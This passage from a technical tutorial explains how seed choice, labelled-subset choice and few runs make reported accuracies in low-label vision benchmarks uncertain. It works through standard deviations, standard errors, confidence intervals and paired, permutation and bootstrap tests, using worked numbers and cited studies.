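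The noise differs between models even within one experiment. *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026) fine-tuned four pre-trained models on chest X-rays and measured AUROC, on which guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. Over three repeat seeds, the standard deviation was at most 0.001 for two of the models, 0.006 for a third and 0.014 for the fourth, CheXWorld. CheXWorld and RadJEPA had tied at 0.616 with the original seed, but over the repeat seeds CheXWorld averaged 0.579 while RadJEPA's average stayed close to 0.616.

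More noise does not always change a ranking. *HIVE-Bench* (2026) trained robot controllers on top of four pre-trained vision networks with three seeds. The SDs of the success rates ranged from 0.18 to 1.74 points, but the four networks ranked in the same order every time because the gaps between them were large enough.

All these experiments reused the same pre-trained networks. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) repeated the pre-training with three seeds, using small vision transformers on ImageNet, and trained classifiers on the frozen features. For I-JEPA, a method that learns by predicting the features of hidden image regions, the SD was 2.3 or 2.9 points, depending on the classifier. For MAE, which reconstructs the pixels of hidden regions, the SD was between 0.0 and 1.1 points. With one kind of classifier, MAE scored 64.5%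 and I-JEPA 62.1%, a gap of about one I-JEPA SD. Three seeds give only a rough estimate of an SD, but the I-JEPA figures are more than 20 times those Picard found by repeating only the fine-tuning.

### Choosing which images to label

With all 1,300 or so ImageNet images per class, there is only one possible labelled subset. With 13 per class, there are a great many, and some are better than others. A simplified classifier shows why the choice matters more as the subset shrinks. Suppose it averages the features of the labelled images in each class and assigns a new image to the class with the nearest average. If the features vary within a class with an SD of σ, and someone draws k of the K available images at random, the subset's average differs from the average of the whole class by about

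σ · √((1/k)(1 − k/K))

With K = 1,300 images per class, the uncertainty in a class average is 0.08σ for 130 labelled images, 0.28σ for 13 and 0.50σ for 4. Cutting the labels from 10% to 1% more than triples it. One reason is that a single mislabelled or atypical image has ten times as much weight in an average of 13 images as in an average of 130.

Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, measured the effect on semi-supervised methods. FixMatch combines pseudo-labelling with consistency regularisation by using a confident prediction on a lightly altered image as the label for a heavily distorted copy. They trained FixMatch and earlier methods, such as MixMatch and ReMixMatch, on CIFAR-10 with five different labelled subsets. The table gives the mean error in per cent and its SD in percentage points.

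| Labels (per class) | FixMatch | ReMixMatch | MixMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (4) | 11.39 ± 3.35 | 19.10 ± 9.64 | 47.54 ± 11.50 |
| 250 (25) | 5.07 ± 0.33 | 5.44 ± 0.05 | 11.05 ± 0.86 |
| 4,000 (400) | 4.31 ± 0.15 | 4.72 ± 0.13 | 6.42 ± 0.10 |

Each figure comes from five runs, so the SDs are rough, but FixMatch's SD at 40 labels is more than 20 times its SD at 4,000. A test set of 10,000 images adds at most half a point, which is too little to explain the difference. At 4,000 labels, the SD of 0.15 is about what Jordan measured from seeds alone, so the choice of subset adds little. From 250 labels to 40, the SD rose tenfold, though by the averaging argument it should have risen only 2.5 times. Semi-supervised training probably adds to the effect because the network learns from its own predictions, so a class it gets wrong early can stay wrong on thousands of unlabelled images.

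Experiments with one labelled image per class can separate the effect of which images are labelled from the effect of the random seed. Sohn and colleagues drew four sets of ten labelled images from CIFAR-10 and trained FixMatch four times on each. Accuracy ranged from 48.58% to 85.32% across all the runs, but varied much less between runs on the same images. All four runs on one set scored between 61% and 67%, and all four on another between 68% and 75%. To test whether image quality was responsible, they sorted CIFAR-10 from the most to the least typical examples of each class. Median accuracy was 78% when training on the most typical examples, 65% on examples from the middle of the order, and 10%, no better than guessing, on the least typical. The sorting relied on models trained with all the labels, so it explains the variation but does not help someone choose images to label.

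Smith and Conovaloff (2020), in *Empirical Perspectives on One-Shot Semi-supervised Learning*, repeated the experiment with six sets of ten images and four runs per set.

| Labelled set | Mean accuracy (%) | SD over four runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | 5 |
| 2 | 71 | 5 |
| 3 | 65 | 2 |
| 4 | 64 | 5 |
| 5 | 45 | 4 |
| 6 | 58 | 6 |

Overall accuracy also hides large differences between runs in the accuracy for individual classes. In four runs on the fourth set, accuracy for cats was 0% three times and 93.2% once. In the run that recognised cats, accuracy for dogs was 0%. The network seems to treat cats and dogs as one class, and the label it gives that class varies by chance from run to run.

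Pre-training does not remove this variance when labels are very scarce. *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* (2026) fine-tuned pre-trained networks on one image per class and found that accuracy could be below 50% or above 80% depending on the images drawn. It concludes that a change of seed can completely determine the ranking of models when a study samples only a few subsets. *A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (Pecher, Srba and Bielikova, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion from 415 papers, most of them about text. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) used a few examples to adapt an object detector to new datasets and repeated the training with three seeds. The standard deviation across seeds averaged 28% of the mean score and was not consistently larger on datasets with small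 test sets.

Papers do not always make clear whether a new seed also draws new labelled images. In *Low-Rank Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models with Fixed-Token Bases* (2026), the seed changes the initial values, the training order and the augmentation, and it can also change the labelled sample, depending on whether the program finds an earlier sample on disk. The spread over "three seeds" may therefore include different sources of variance in different papers.

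### Subset variance and training variance

The score of a run can be written as

score = μ + s + t

where μ is the method's average accuracy over all possible labelled subsets and seeds, s is the effect of the particular subset, and t is the effect of everything else that varies, such as initial weights and data order. The subset effect averages zero over all subsets, and the training effect averages zero over repeated runs on any one subset. The variances then add:

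total variance = subset variance + training variance

The six within-set variances in Smith and Conovaloff's table average about 22, so the training SD is about 4.7 points. The variance of the six means is about 79, but about 5.5 of that (22/4) is training noise, because each mean is based on only four runs. Subtracting it leaves a subset variance of about 73, or an SD of 8.6 points. By this rough calculation, the choice of ten images accounts for about three quarters of the total variance. The estimate depends heavily on the set that scored 45%. Without it, the subset SD falls to about 4 points, slightly below the training SD.

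The split determines what repeated runs can reveal. Suppose a method has a subset SD of 2 points and a training SD of 1 point. A researcher trains it with three seeds on one labelled subset and reports the mean. The three runs share the same subset effect, so averaging reduces only the training variance. The true standard error (SE), the typical distance of the mean from μ, is

√(2² + 1²/3) = 2.08

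The researcher cannot see the subset effect, however. The three scores spread with an SD of about 1 point, and dividing by √3 gives a reported SE of about 0.58. The uncertainty is more than three times as large as it appears. With one seed on each of three subsets, both effects change between runs, and the SE is

√((2² + 1²)/3) = 1.29

The scores now show both kinds of variation, so the reported SE is also about 1.29. The table extends the example to other designs.

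| Design | Runs | True SE | Typical reported SE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seeds on one subset | 3 | 2.08 | 0.58 |
| 100 seeds on one subset | 100 | 2.00 | 0.10 |
| 1 seed on each of 3 subsets | 3 | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| 3 seeds on each of 3 subsets | 9 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 1 seed on each of 9 subsets | 9 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The reported value for three seeds on each of three subsets assumes the researcher first averages the runs on each subset. Nine runs on nine subsets give a more precise estimate than nine runs on three. They take the same amount of training but need more labels. Two runs on different subsets would have an SE of 1.58, which is lower than the SE of a hundred seeds on one subset.

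Bouthillier and colleagues derive the general form of this result for any source that a researcher leaves fixed. If one run has variance V, and runs that share the fixed source have correlation ρ, the variance of the mean of k runs is

V/k + ((k−1)/k) · ρV

The first term shrinks as k grows, but the second approaches ρV. In the example V is 5 and ρ is 4/5, so the variance of the mean never falls below 4. They tested the effect by holding the hyperparameter search fixed. When they varied only the initial weights, 100 runs were at best as precise as two fully independent ones. When they varied everything except the search, 100 runs were as precise as 2 to 100 independent ones, depending on the task. Both approaches took the same computing time.

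### The shared 1% list for ImageNet

The fixed list of 12,811 ImageNet images is a single subset, so papers that use it can reduce their reported uncertainty by running more seeds without much improving their estimate of the method's general accuracy. Replication by other laboratories has the same limit if they use the same list.

The subset SD for this list is probably much smaller than the 2 points in the example, because lucky and unlucky draws partly cancel across ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The FixMatch experiments support this. With four labels per class, five methods had SDs of 3.35 to 11.50 points on the 10 classes of CIFAR-10, but 0.88 to 3.01 on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. With 25 labels per class, the SDs on CIFAR-100 were 0.11 to 0.37. By extrapolation, a subset SD of a few tenths of a point seems plausible at 13 labels per class and 1,000 classes.

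Even a subset SD of a few tenths of a point would matter for close results. With a subset SD of 0.3 and a training SD of 0.1, three seeds on the shared list would give an SE of 0.06 when the true value was 0.31. In the ImageNet table at the start, C-BYOL leads MULAN by 0.2 points at 1% of the labels. Some of the subset's effect would be the same for both methods and cancel in the comparison, but an image can help one method more than another, and that difference would remain. Extra seeds on the same 12,811 images could not show whether C-BYOL would still lead on a different list. BYOL's lead of 4.1 points over DINO is too large for the choice of images to explain, if the SD is only a few tenths.

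Using a fixed pre-trained network, as in the V-JEPA experiment, causes the same problem. The reported SD does not include the variance from pre-training, which was 2 to 3 points for I-JEPA.

Sharing several lists of labelled images, rather than one, lets researchers compare methods on identical images and also see how much the choice of images matters. STL-10, a benchmark of 5,000 labelled and 100,000 unlabelled images in ten classes, comes with several predefined subsets of 1,000 labelled images. Sohn and colleagues ran every method on the same five subsets and reported the spread, which for FixMatch was 0.63 or 1.50 points depending on the augmentation.

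## Reading a mean and standard deviation from a few runs

Papers that repeat their runs usually report a mean ± a second number. For example, FixMatch's error of 11.39 ± 3.35 with 40 labels summarises five runs on five labelled subsets. The second number can be a standard deviation, a standard error or half the width of a confidence interval. For the same three scores, the largest of these can be more than four times the smallest.

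Suppose two methods, A and B, learn from 1% of ImageNet's labels. A researcher draws three labelled subsets and runs each method once on each subset, with a new seed for every run. The table gives the top-1 accuracies in per cent.

| Labelled subset | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.1 | 55.0 |
| 2 | 55.3 | 56.4 |
| 3 | 53.8 | 54.9 |
| Mean | 54.4 | 55.4 |
| SD | 0.79 | 0.84 |

### Mean, SD, SE and confidence interval

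The mean x̄ of k scores is their sum divided by k. The sample variance is

s² = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (k − 1)

and the sample SD, s, is its square root. A's scores differ from their mean by −0.3, +0.9 and −0.6. The squares add up to 1.26, half of that is 0.63, and the square root is 0.79. The formula divides by k − 1 because the scores lie closer to their own mean than to the method's true mean, so dividing by k would make the variance too small on average.

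The SD describes how much single runs scatter, and extra runs do not make it smaller. The SE of the mean does shrink as runs are added:

SE = s / √k

For A this is 0.79/√3 = 0.46 points.

In this formula k is the number of independent runs, which may be far fewer than the number of measurements. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, gives the example of a student who simulates a million data packets in one run and calculates an SE with k = 1,000,000. The packets share one seed and one network layout, so the student has a single observation. Likewise, 50,000 test images scored by one trained model give one observation of the method.

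A 95% confidence interval for the true mean is

x̄ ± t · s/√k

If many researchers repeated the whole experiment and calculated an interval this way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true mean. The multiplier t allows for s being an estimate. It is 4.30 for three runs and 2.78 for five, according to Purdue University's *Critical Values for Student's t-Distribution*. The more familiar multiplier of 1.96 suits large samples. With three runs, an interval of ±1.96 SE contains the true mean only about 81% of the time, and ±1 SE about 58%.

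A's interval is 54.4 ± 1.97, or 52.4 to 56.4, and B's is 53.4 to 57.5. The result of a single run of A on a newly drawn subset is more uncertain because individual runs also vary around the mean. The range for one new run is x̄ ± t·s·√(1 + 1/k), which for A is 50.5 to 58.3.

### How poorly a few runs measure the spread

Three scores say little about the true SD. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a 95% interval for the true SD runs from

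s · √((k−1)/χ²_high) to s · √((k−1)/χ²_low)

where the two χ² values cut off the top and bottom 2.5% of the chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. The University of South Carolina's *Upper tail probabilities of chi-squared distributions* lists 7.38 and 0.0506 for three runs, and 11.14 and 0.484 for five. The table shows the resulting intervals as multiples of the observed SD.

| Runs | t multiplier | 95% interval for the mean | 95% interval for the true SD |
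|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | x̄ ± 9.0 s | 0.45 s to 32 s |
| 3 | 4.30 | x̄ ± 2.5 s | 0.52 s to 6.3 s |
| 5 | 2.78 | x̄ ± 1.2 s | 0.60 s to 2.9 s |
| 10 | 2.26 | x̄ ± 0.7 s | 0.69 s to 1.8 s |

A's observed SD of 0.79 is therefore compatible with a true SD from 0.4 to 5.0 points. Krishnamachari recommends a practical minimum of ten seeds, which few vision papers reach.

The width of these intervals matters for claims that one method is more stable than another. If two methods have the same true SD and each is run three times, their observed SDs will differ by a factor of three or more in about one comparison out of five. One observed SD has to be more than six times the other for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. FixMatch's increase in SD from 0.15 at 4,000 labels to 3.35 at 40 labels is large enough to be significant. With five runs at each label count, the intervals for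 the true SD are 0.09 to 0.43 and 2.0 to 9.6, which do not overlap.

The observed SD is also too small on average. The sample variance is unbiased, but taking its square root pulls high values down more than low ones. For normally distributed scores, the shortfall is 11% with three runs and 6% with five. About 63% of three-run experiments give an SD below the true one, and 22% give less than half the true value.

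Some software makes the problem worse by dividing by k instead of k − 1. This shrinks a three-run SD by a further 18%, because √(2/3) is 0.82, and the two effects together make it 28% too small on average. By default, NumPy divides by k and PyTorch by k − 1. NumPy's default would give A an SD of 0.65.

All of these figures assume a normal distribution, and Minitab's *1-Sample Standard Deviation Test* warns that the chi-squared method is extremely sensitive to that assumption. Scores from very few labels can be far from normal. If a method fails completely on one labelled subset in ten, there is a 73% chance that three runs will include no failure, and the paper will then report a small SD.

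### What "±" can mean

The table shows five ways to print A's three scores.

| Quantity after "±" | Result for A |
|---|---|
| SD, dividing by k − 1 | 54.4 ± 0.79 |
| SD, dividing by k | 54.4 ± 0.65 |
| SE | 54.4 ± 0.46 |
| 95% interval with the multiplier 1.96 | 54.4 ± 0.90 |
| 95% interval with the t multiplier | 54.4 ± 1.97 |

If a paper reports "± 0.5" from three runs without explaining it, the SD could be 0.2 (if 0.5 is the half-width of a t-based 95% interval) or 0.87 (if 0.5 is the SE).

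The reader also needs to know whether the seed, the labelled subset, or both changed between scores. In image segmentation, where a model outlines objects, every test image gets its own score, so some papers report the SD over test images for one trained model. That SD reflects how much the images differ in difficulty and doesn't measure variation between training runs. An interval can also describe how precisely a finite test set measures one model's performance. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) studies intervals of this kind, which the US Food and Drug Administration requires when companies submit AI medical devices for approval.

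Intervals are too narrow if they treat test examples that depend on one another as independent. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (Reinke, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of calculating intervals for models that analyse surgical videos. The usual method treated every frame as independent. The other resampled whole videos and then frames within them, because frames from one operation resemble each other. Its intervals were more than twice as wide for outlining instruments and 7 to 13 times as wide for recognising the surgeon's actions.

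Behbahani, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) label their intervals clearly in *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection*. They trained a waste detector on 86 photographs with four seeds and tested it on 31 others. They explain that their 95% bootstrap intervals cover variation among the four runs but not the uncertainty from new photographs or a different data split. The bootstrap repeatedly resamples the observed scores with replacement and measures how much their mean varies.

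With so few runs, a bootstrap interval is too narrow to be called a 95% interval. The mean of any resample lies between the lowest and highest observed scores, so the interval cannot extend beyond them. If scores are equally likely to fall above or below the true mean, then with three runs, all the scores fall on the same side of it a quarter of the time, and the interval misses it. A three-run interval therefore contains the true mean at most 75% of the time, and a four-run interval at most 87.5%.

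Many papers do not explain what "±" means. Reinke and colleagues checked 46 papers on surgical AI from the 2023 conference of MICCAI, a medical-imaging society, and found that 21.7% did not explain whether the numbers after "±" were SDs or something else. In 81% of the 21 cases where they looked for how an SD had been calculated, the paper did not explain it. Reporting SDs has become more common in some fields. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) found that the share of papers on learning from network-structured data that regularly report SDs rose from 36.4% in 2017 to roughly 80% since 2022.

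To find out what an error bar means, readers can check the table's caption first, then the description of the experiments and the appendix. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS asks authors to state in a checklist whether an error bar is an SD or an SE, which sources of variation it captures and how they calculated it. Eve and colleagues reproduce this checklist with their paper. If a paper doesn't explain its error bars, the published code often shows how they were calculated. Division by √k produces an SE, and a factor of 1.96 produces an interval. If the individual scores are published, readers can recalculate the statistics themselves.

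### Intervals over few-shot test episodes

Few-shot learning, which tests how well a model learns new classes from a handful of labelled images, has its own convention for "±". Researchers usually generate hundreds of small tasks, called episodes, from one dataset. A typical episode has five classes, with five labelled images per class for learning and fifteen per class for testing. Papers report the mean accuracy over all episodes ± 1.96 SE.

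Lafargue, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Oops, I Sampled it Again*, showed that these intervals are often far too narrow for the way people read them. An episode uses 100 images, and the test part of DTD, a dataset of textures, has only 840, so 600 episodes use each image about 71 times on average. The SE formula nevertheless treats the episodes as independent. Lafargue and colleagues recalculated the results with episodes that share no images, stopping when the images ran out, which gave eight episodes for DTD. The table shows accuracies for CLIP, a network pre-trained on images and their captions, with a linear classifier trained on each episode.

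| Dataset | Test images | 600 episodes that reuse images | Episodes that share no images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTD (textures) | 840 | 79.59 ± 0.52 | 84.00 ± 4.50 |
| Aircraft | 1,500 | 75.79 ± 0.85 | 69.90 ± 5.59 |
| Traffic Signs | 39,252 | 82.99 ± 0.87 | 77.02 ± 0.92 |
| Quickdraw (drawings) | 7,710,295 | 75.79 ± 0.66 | 75.54 ± 0.36 |

The usual interval shows how much the mean would move if someone drew another 600 episodes from the same images. To know how a method does on textures in general, readers need a second kind of interval that also allows for a different set of images. On DTD, a texture dataset, the usual intervals separated all four combinations of two pre-trained networks and two ways of adapting them, while intervals of the second kind were wider and all overlapped. On Quickdraw, the usual interval is the wider of the two, because the dataset's 7.7 million images allow far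 more than 600 separate episodes.

In one comparison on Traffic Signs, the method that won under the usual intervals lost when Lafargue and colleagues compared the two methods on the same non-overlapping episodes. They take this as evidence that a method can win on one dataset and lose on the wider population of images. The reversal could also come from a difference in the classes tested. The two procedures gave means about 6 points apart, much more than either interval can account for, so they probably did not test the same mix of classes. Such datasets often have very uneven numbers of images per class, and a procedure that uses up the images may draw the large classes more often. The evidence that the usual intervals are too narrow on small datasets does not depend on this case.

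### The difference between A and B

B's mean is 1.03 points higher than A's. If the six scores are independent, the uncertainty of the difference combines the two SEs:

SE of the difference = √(0.46² + 0.48²) = 0.67

Each method contributes two degrees of freedom, for a total of four, so the t multiplier is 2.78, the same as for five runs of one method. The 95% interval for the difference is 1.03 ± 1.85, or about −0.8 to +2.9. The scores are compatible with B being almost three points better than A or slightly worse, so they do not show that the methods are equally good. This analysis ignores that both methods used the same three subsets, which a paired comparison takes into account.

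Krishnamachari recommends concluding that one method is better if this interval for the difference excludes zero. Many readers instead check whether the two "±" ranges overlap. For A and B, that depends on the type of bar. The SD bars and the 95% intervals overlap, but the SE bars, which run from 53.9 to 54.9 and from 54.9 to 55.9, miss each other by less than 0.1 points.

The next table shows how large the gap between two means must be before their error bars stop overlapping, for each type of bar, assuming both methods have the same SD. The last row gives the gap at which the interval for the difference excludes zero.

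| Gap needed, in SDs | 3 runs each | 5 runs each | 10 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| SE bars separate | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| SD bars separate | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 95% t intervals separate | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Interval for the difference excludes zero | 2.3 | 1.5 | 0.9 |

SE bars that do not overlap are weak evidence of a difference, however many runs there are. Non-overlapping 95% intervals are strong evidence, but requiring them is stricter than necessary. With three runs, a gap of three SDs is enough for the interval for the difference to exclude zero, although the two methods' own intervals still overlap widely. Checking whether SD bars overlap happens to give nearly the right answer with three runs. But SD bars do not shrink as runs are added, so with ten runs they can overlap heavily even when the difference is clear.

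The same caution applies to surveys that count overlaps. In *Confidence intervals uncovered*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2024) examined 221 papers on medical image segmentation and found that 54.8% reported no variability. For 77 of the papers, they estimated the missing SDs and built a 95% interval around the winner's mean. In 64.9% of these papers, the mean of the second-best method lay inside that interval. This shows that the winning scores were imprecise, but not that these winners were no better than the runners-up. Methods tested on the same images tend to do poorly on the same ones, and much of that shared variation cancels in the difference between their scores.

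### Bold type and single runs

Results tables usually print the highest mean in bold. One mean is almost always the highest, even if the methods are equally good, so bold type alone is no evidence of a real difference. If A were truly half a point better than B, with an SE of 0.67 for the difference, B would still have the higher mean in about 23% of experiments.

*False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 347 classification and segmentation papers from MICCAI 2023. More than 80% printed the top result in bold, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers tested whether the difference was significant. The median lead in accuracy was one percentage point and the median classification test set had 500 images. A one-point lead on a test set of that size is five more images classified correctly. For 86% of the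 classification papers, the estimated probability that the winning method was not really better than the second-best was above 5%.

The papers did not report how often two models get the same images right, so the calculation used typical values. It covered only the noise from a finite test set. ImageNet has 50,000 validation images, a hundred times the median test set size in that survey, so this noise is much smaller there. Variation between training runs and labelled subsets would add to it in both settings.

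Many tables, including the ImageNet comparison with MULAN, give one run per method and no SD. A single run shows that the method can reach that score, and it measures that trained model's accuracy to within about 0.2 points (one SD) on ImageNet's validation images. It is also an unbiased estimate of the method's mean accuracy, provided it was not chosen as the best of several runs. It gives no information about the spread between runs, and the SD formula would divide zero by zero.

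Du (2025), in *When +1% Is Not Enough*, compared the single-run gain from changes to the training recipe with the mean gain over three seeds. Du trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and on a version of it with human labelling errors. The changes were label smoothing, which makes the training labels slightly less certain, and label smoothing combined with stronger augmentation.

| Dataset and change | Gain in a single run (points) | Mean gain over three seeds (points) |
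|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, label smoothing | 2.29 | 1.82 |
| CIFAR-10, smoothing and augmentation | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| Noisy labels, label smoothing | 1.88 | 1.02 |
| Noisy labels, smoothing and augmentation | 0.66 | 0.93 |

The single run's results ranged from a third of the three-seed mean to almost twice that mean. With noisy labels, label smoothing alone looked nearly three times as useful as the combination in the single run, but their three-seed means were almost equal.

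To judge a gap between two single runs, a reader has to use an SD from similar experiments. The difference between two independent runs has √2 times the SD of one run, so a gap needs to exceed about 2.8 single-run SDs before it is unlikely to be due to chance. On Kinetics-400 with 1% of the labels, *Cross-Model Pseudo-Labeling* leads the earlier multiview method by 0.6 points. Another method had SDs of 0.2 to 0.5 points at that label fraction, which would put the threshold between 0.6 and 1.4 points.

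BYOL's 4.1-point lead over DINO with 1% of ImageNet's labels would exceed the threshold for any SD below about 1.5 points. The SD across repeated pre-training runs could be higher than that, as it was for I-JEPA, but it can't be estimated from one score per method.

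## Testing whether one method beats another

Methods A and B ran on the same three labelled subsets, and B scored higher than A on every one. The interval of −0.8 to +2.9 points for B's lead was calculated as if the six scores were independent, so it doesn't account for this pairing.

| Labelled subset | A | B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.1 | 55.0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 55.3 | 56.4 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 53.8 | 54.9 | 1.1 |
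| Mean | 54.4 | 55.4 | 1.03 |
| SD | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.12 |

A paired comparison treats the three differences as the scores of one method. Their SE is 0.12/√3 = 0.067, and the t multiplier for three values is 4.30, so the 95% interval for B's lead is 0.75 to 1.32 points. This interval excludes zero and is less than a sixth as wide as the unpaired interval.

### What pairing removes

Subset 2 was a lucky draw for both methods. A scored 1.2 points higher on it than on subset 1, and B scored 1.4 points higher. When a score is split into the method's average μ, a subset effect s and a training effect t, the difference between B and A on one subset is

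(μ_B − μ_A) + (s_B − s_A) + (t_B − t_A)

If a subset helps both methods equally, its effect cancels. The training noise of both runs remains, and so does any part of the subset effect that differs between the methods. In terms of the correlation r between the paired scores, the variance of the difference is

SD_A² + SD_B² − 2r · SD_A · SD_B

The invented scores of A and B have a correlation of r = 0.99, higher than most real experiments will give. If the subset SD is 2 points, the training SD is 1 point and the subset effect is the same for both methods, r is 0.8 and pairing cuts the variance of the difference from 10 to 2.

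With three runs per method, pairing also reduces the degrees of freedom from four to two, which raises the t multiplier for a 95% interval from 2.78 to 4.30. Pairing then narrows the interval only if the correlation r between paired scores is above about 0.58. With ten runs per method, the threshold falls to about 0.14.

If every pair uses the same labelled subset, as with ImageNet's shared 1% list, s_B − s_A is the same in every pair, so the interval describes the gap on that subset only.

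### When a shared seed pairs nothing

Researchers often pair runs by giving both methods the same seed number. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, shows that pairing reduces the variance of the difference in scores when the two methods' scores are positively correlated across seeds. Pairing has no effect on the variance when the correlation is zero and increases it when the correlation is negative.

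Sharma's own experiment was a favourable case. It compared tax policies learned in a simulated economy with and without a universal basic income, using 22 shared seeds, and the correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. Sharma suggests that the seed largely determines which of a few broad tax regimes the learning settles into, with or without the basic income.

Two image classifiers have less randomness that they can share. If A and B have different architectures, the same random numbers fill different weights. Even with one architecture, identical initial weights do little to align two runs, as Jordan's experiment with a single altered weight showed. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, measured the correlation in several sets of seed-matched runs. On CIFAR-10, it was −0.23 between two optimisers and −0.44 between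 two activation functions, with ten pairs each. Neither was distinguishable from zero. In their other comparisons, on text tasks, it ranged from −0.51 to +0.80.

With three runs per method, pairing can weaken a test, because it gives up two degrees of freedom without reducing the variance if the paired runs are uncorrelated. This is an exception to the advice of Bouthillier and colleagues, who recommend pairing whenever in doubt because it does no harm.

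Krishnamachari warns that two programs that start from the same random seed may use up random numbers at different rates, after which they no longer share any random events. Krishnamachari recommends generating the shared conditions once, replaying them for both methods and giving each method its own generator for everything else. When labels are scarce, this means drawing each labelled subset once, saving the list of images and training both methods on it.

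### Welch's t-test and the paired t-test

A significance test produces a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the methods were equally good on average. By convention, researchers call a gap significant when p is below 0.05. The tests below are two-sided, so they count large gaps in either direction.

Welch's t-test compares two independent sets of scores, and unlike the older Student's version it does not require the two methods to have the same SD. It divides the gap between the means by the SE of the difference:

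t = (x̄_B − x̄_A) / √(s_A²/k_A + s_B²/k_B)

In the example, t = 1.03/0.67 = 1.55. The formula for the degrees of freedom depends on both SDs and gives 4.0 here. The p-value is 0.20.

The paired t-test divides the mean difference by its standard error, which gives t = 1.03/0.067 = 15.5 with two degrees of freedom and p = 0.004.

The p-value of 0.004 relies on three differences that happen to lie close together. It is correct if the differences between the methods are normally distributed, but three values are too few to check that. Three subsets can also easily miss a rare failure of B.

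Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, evaluated several statistical tests by simulation. They drew scores for two methods with equal averages, applied each test at the 5% level and repeated this 1,000 times for each setting. When one method's scores were normally distributed and the other's were skewed with twice the standard deviation, all the tests that compare means had a false positive rate of about 10%, even with many runs.

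Rank tests replace scores with their order, and researchers often recommend them for irregular data. In these simulations, the Mann-Whitney test for unpaired scores did worse than the t-tests whenever one distribution was skewed and the other symmetric, and adding runs made it worse still. The test responds to differences in the shape of two distributions as well as in their averages, and the shapes differ when one method occasionally collapses with few labels and the other never does.

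### Permutation tests and their smallest p-values

A permutation test does not assume that the scores are normally distributed. If A and B were equally good and equally variable, it would not matter which three of the six scores were labelled "B". The test tries every assignment of the labels and counts how often the gap between the means is at least as large as the observed one. Six scores can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways, and six of these give a gap of 1.03 points or more in either direction, so p = 0.30.

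The paired version is called a sign-flip test. If neither method were better, each difference would be as likely to be negative as positive. Three differences have eight combinations of signs, and only two, all positive and all negative, give a mean at least 1.03 from zero, so the p-value is 2/8 = 0.25.

The p-value could not have been lower, even if B had won by 30 points on every subset. The table gives the smallest p-value each test can produce.

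| Runs per method, or pairs | Unpaired permutation test | Paired sign-flip test |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.029 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.031 |

With three runs per method, neither a paired nor an unpaired two-sided permutation test can give a p-value below 0.05. The paired test needs at least six pairs, and with six it gives p = 0.031 only if the same method wins every pair. The exact versions of the common rank tests have the same limits.

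Colas and colleagues found high false-alarm rates for the permutation test with fewer than five runs per method, and advise against using it with fewer than ten. A test that goes through all the relabellings cannot give false alarms with three runs each, because its p-value never falls below 0.10, so the high rates probably came from how they programmed the test. With ten runs per method there is no disagreement. Bosma, Peeters and colleagues (2023), in *Reproducibility of Training Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Analysis*, simulated 30,000 comparisons between identical methods, and the permutation test found a difference in 4.7% of them.

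### Bootstrap intervals and false alarms

A bootstrap comparison resamples each method's scores, recalculates the gap thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The gap counts as a difference if the interval excludes zero. For paired runs, the bootstrap resamples the differences between paired scores. With the example's three differences, the interval is 0.9 to 1.1 points, barely a third as wide as the one from the paired t-test.

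Bootstrap intervals for the gap between two methods are too narrow when runs are few, as they are for a single method. The spread of the resampled means reflects an SD that divides by the number of runs, k, instead of k − 1, which understates the variance by half with two runs and by a third with three. The bootstrap also doesn't allow for uncertainty in the SD, whereas the t multiplier does. Knopov and Shvai show that with two runs per method, the bootstrap interval spans the lowest to the highest of the four possible gaps between a run of one method and a run of the other. It therefore excludes zero whenever the two methods' scores do not overlap, which happens one time in three when the methods are identical.

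They also simulated comparisons with two runs each in which the variation between runs was larger than the noise from the test set. The nominal 95% intervals from their more careful bootstrap, which resamples both runs and test images, contained the true difference 84% of the time, and 73% of the time when the runs tended to make the same mistakes.

Recommendations for the minimum number of runs for a bootstrap vary. Krishnamachari prefers t-based intervals below about eight runs. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) advises against bootstrap tests with fewer than 20. Colas and colleagues found very high false-alarm rates up to about 40 runs per method and put the minimum at 50. By all of these recommendations, three or five runs are too few for a bootstrap.

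Du combines a bootstrap with a sign-flip test to guard against exaggerated claims from few runs. The protocol trains the baseline and the new variant with the same seeds and records the difference for each seed. From these differences, it calculates a bootstrap interval corrected for bias and skew, and a sign-flip p-value. The variant counts as better only if the whole interval lies above zero and p is below 0.05.

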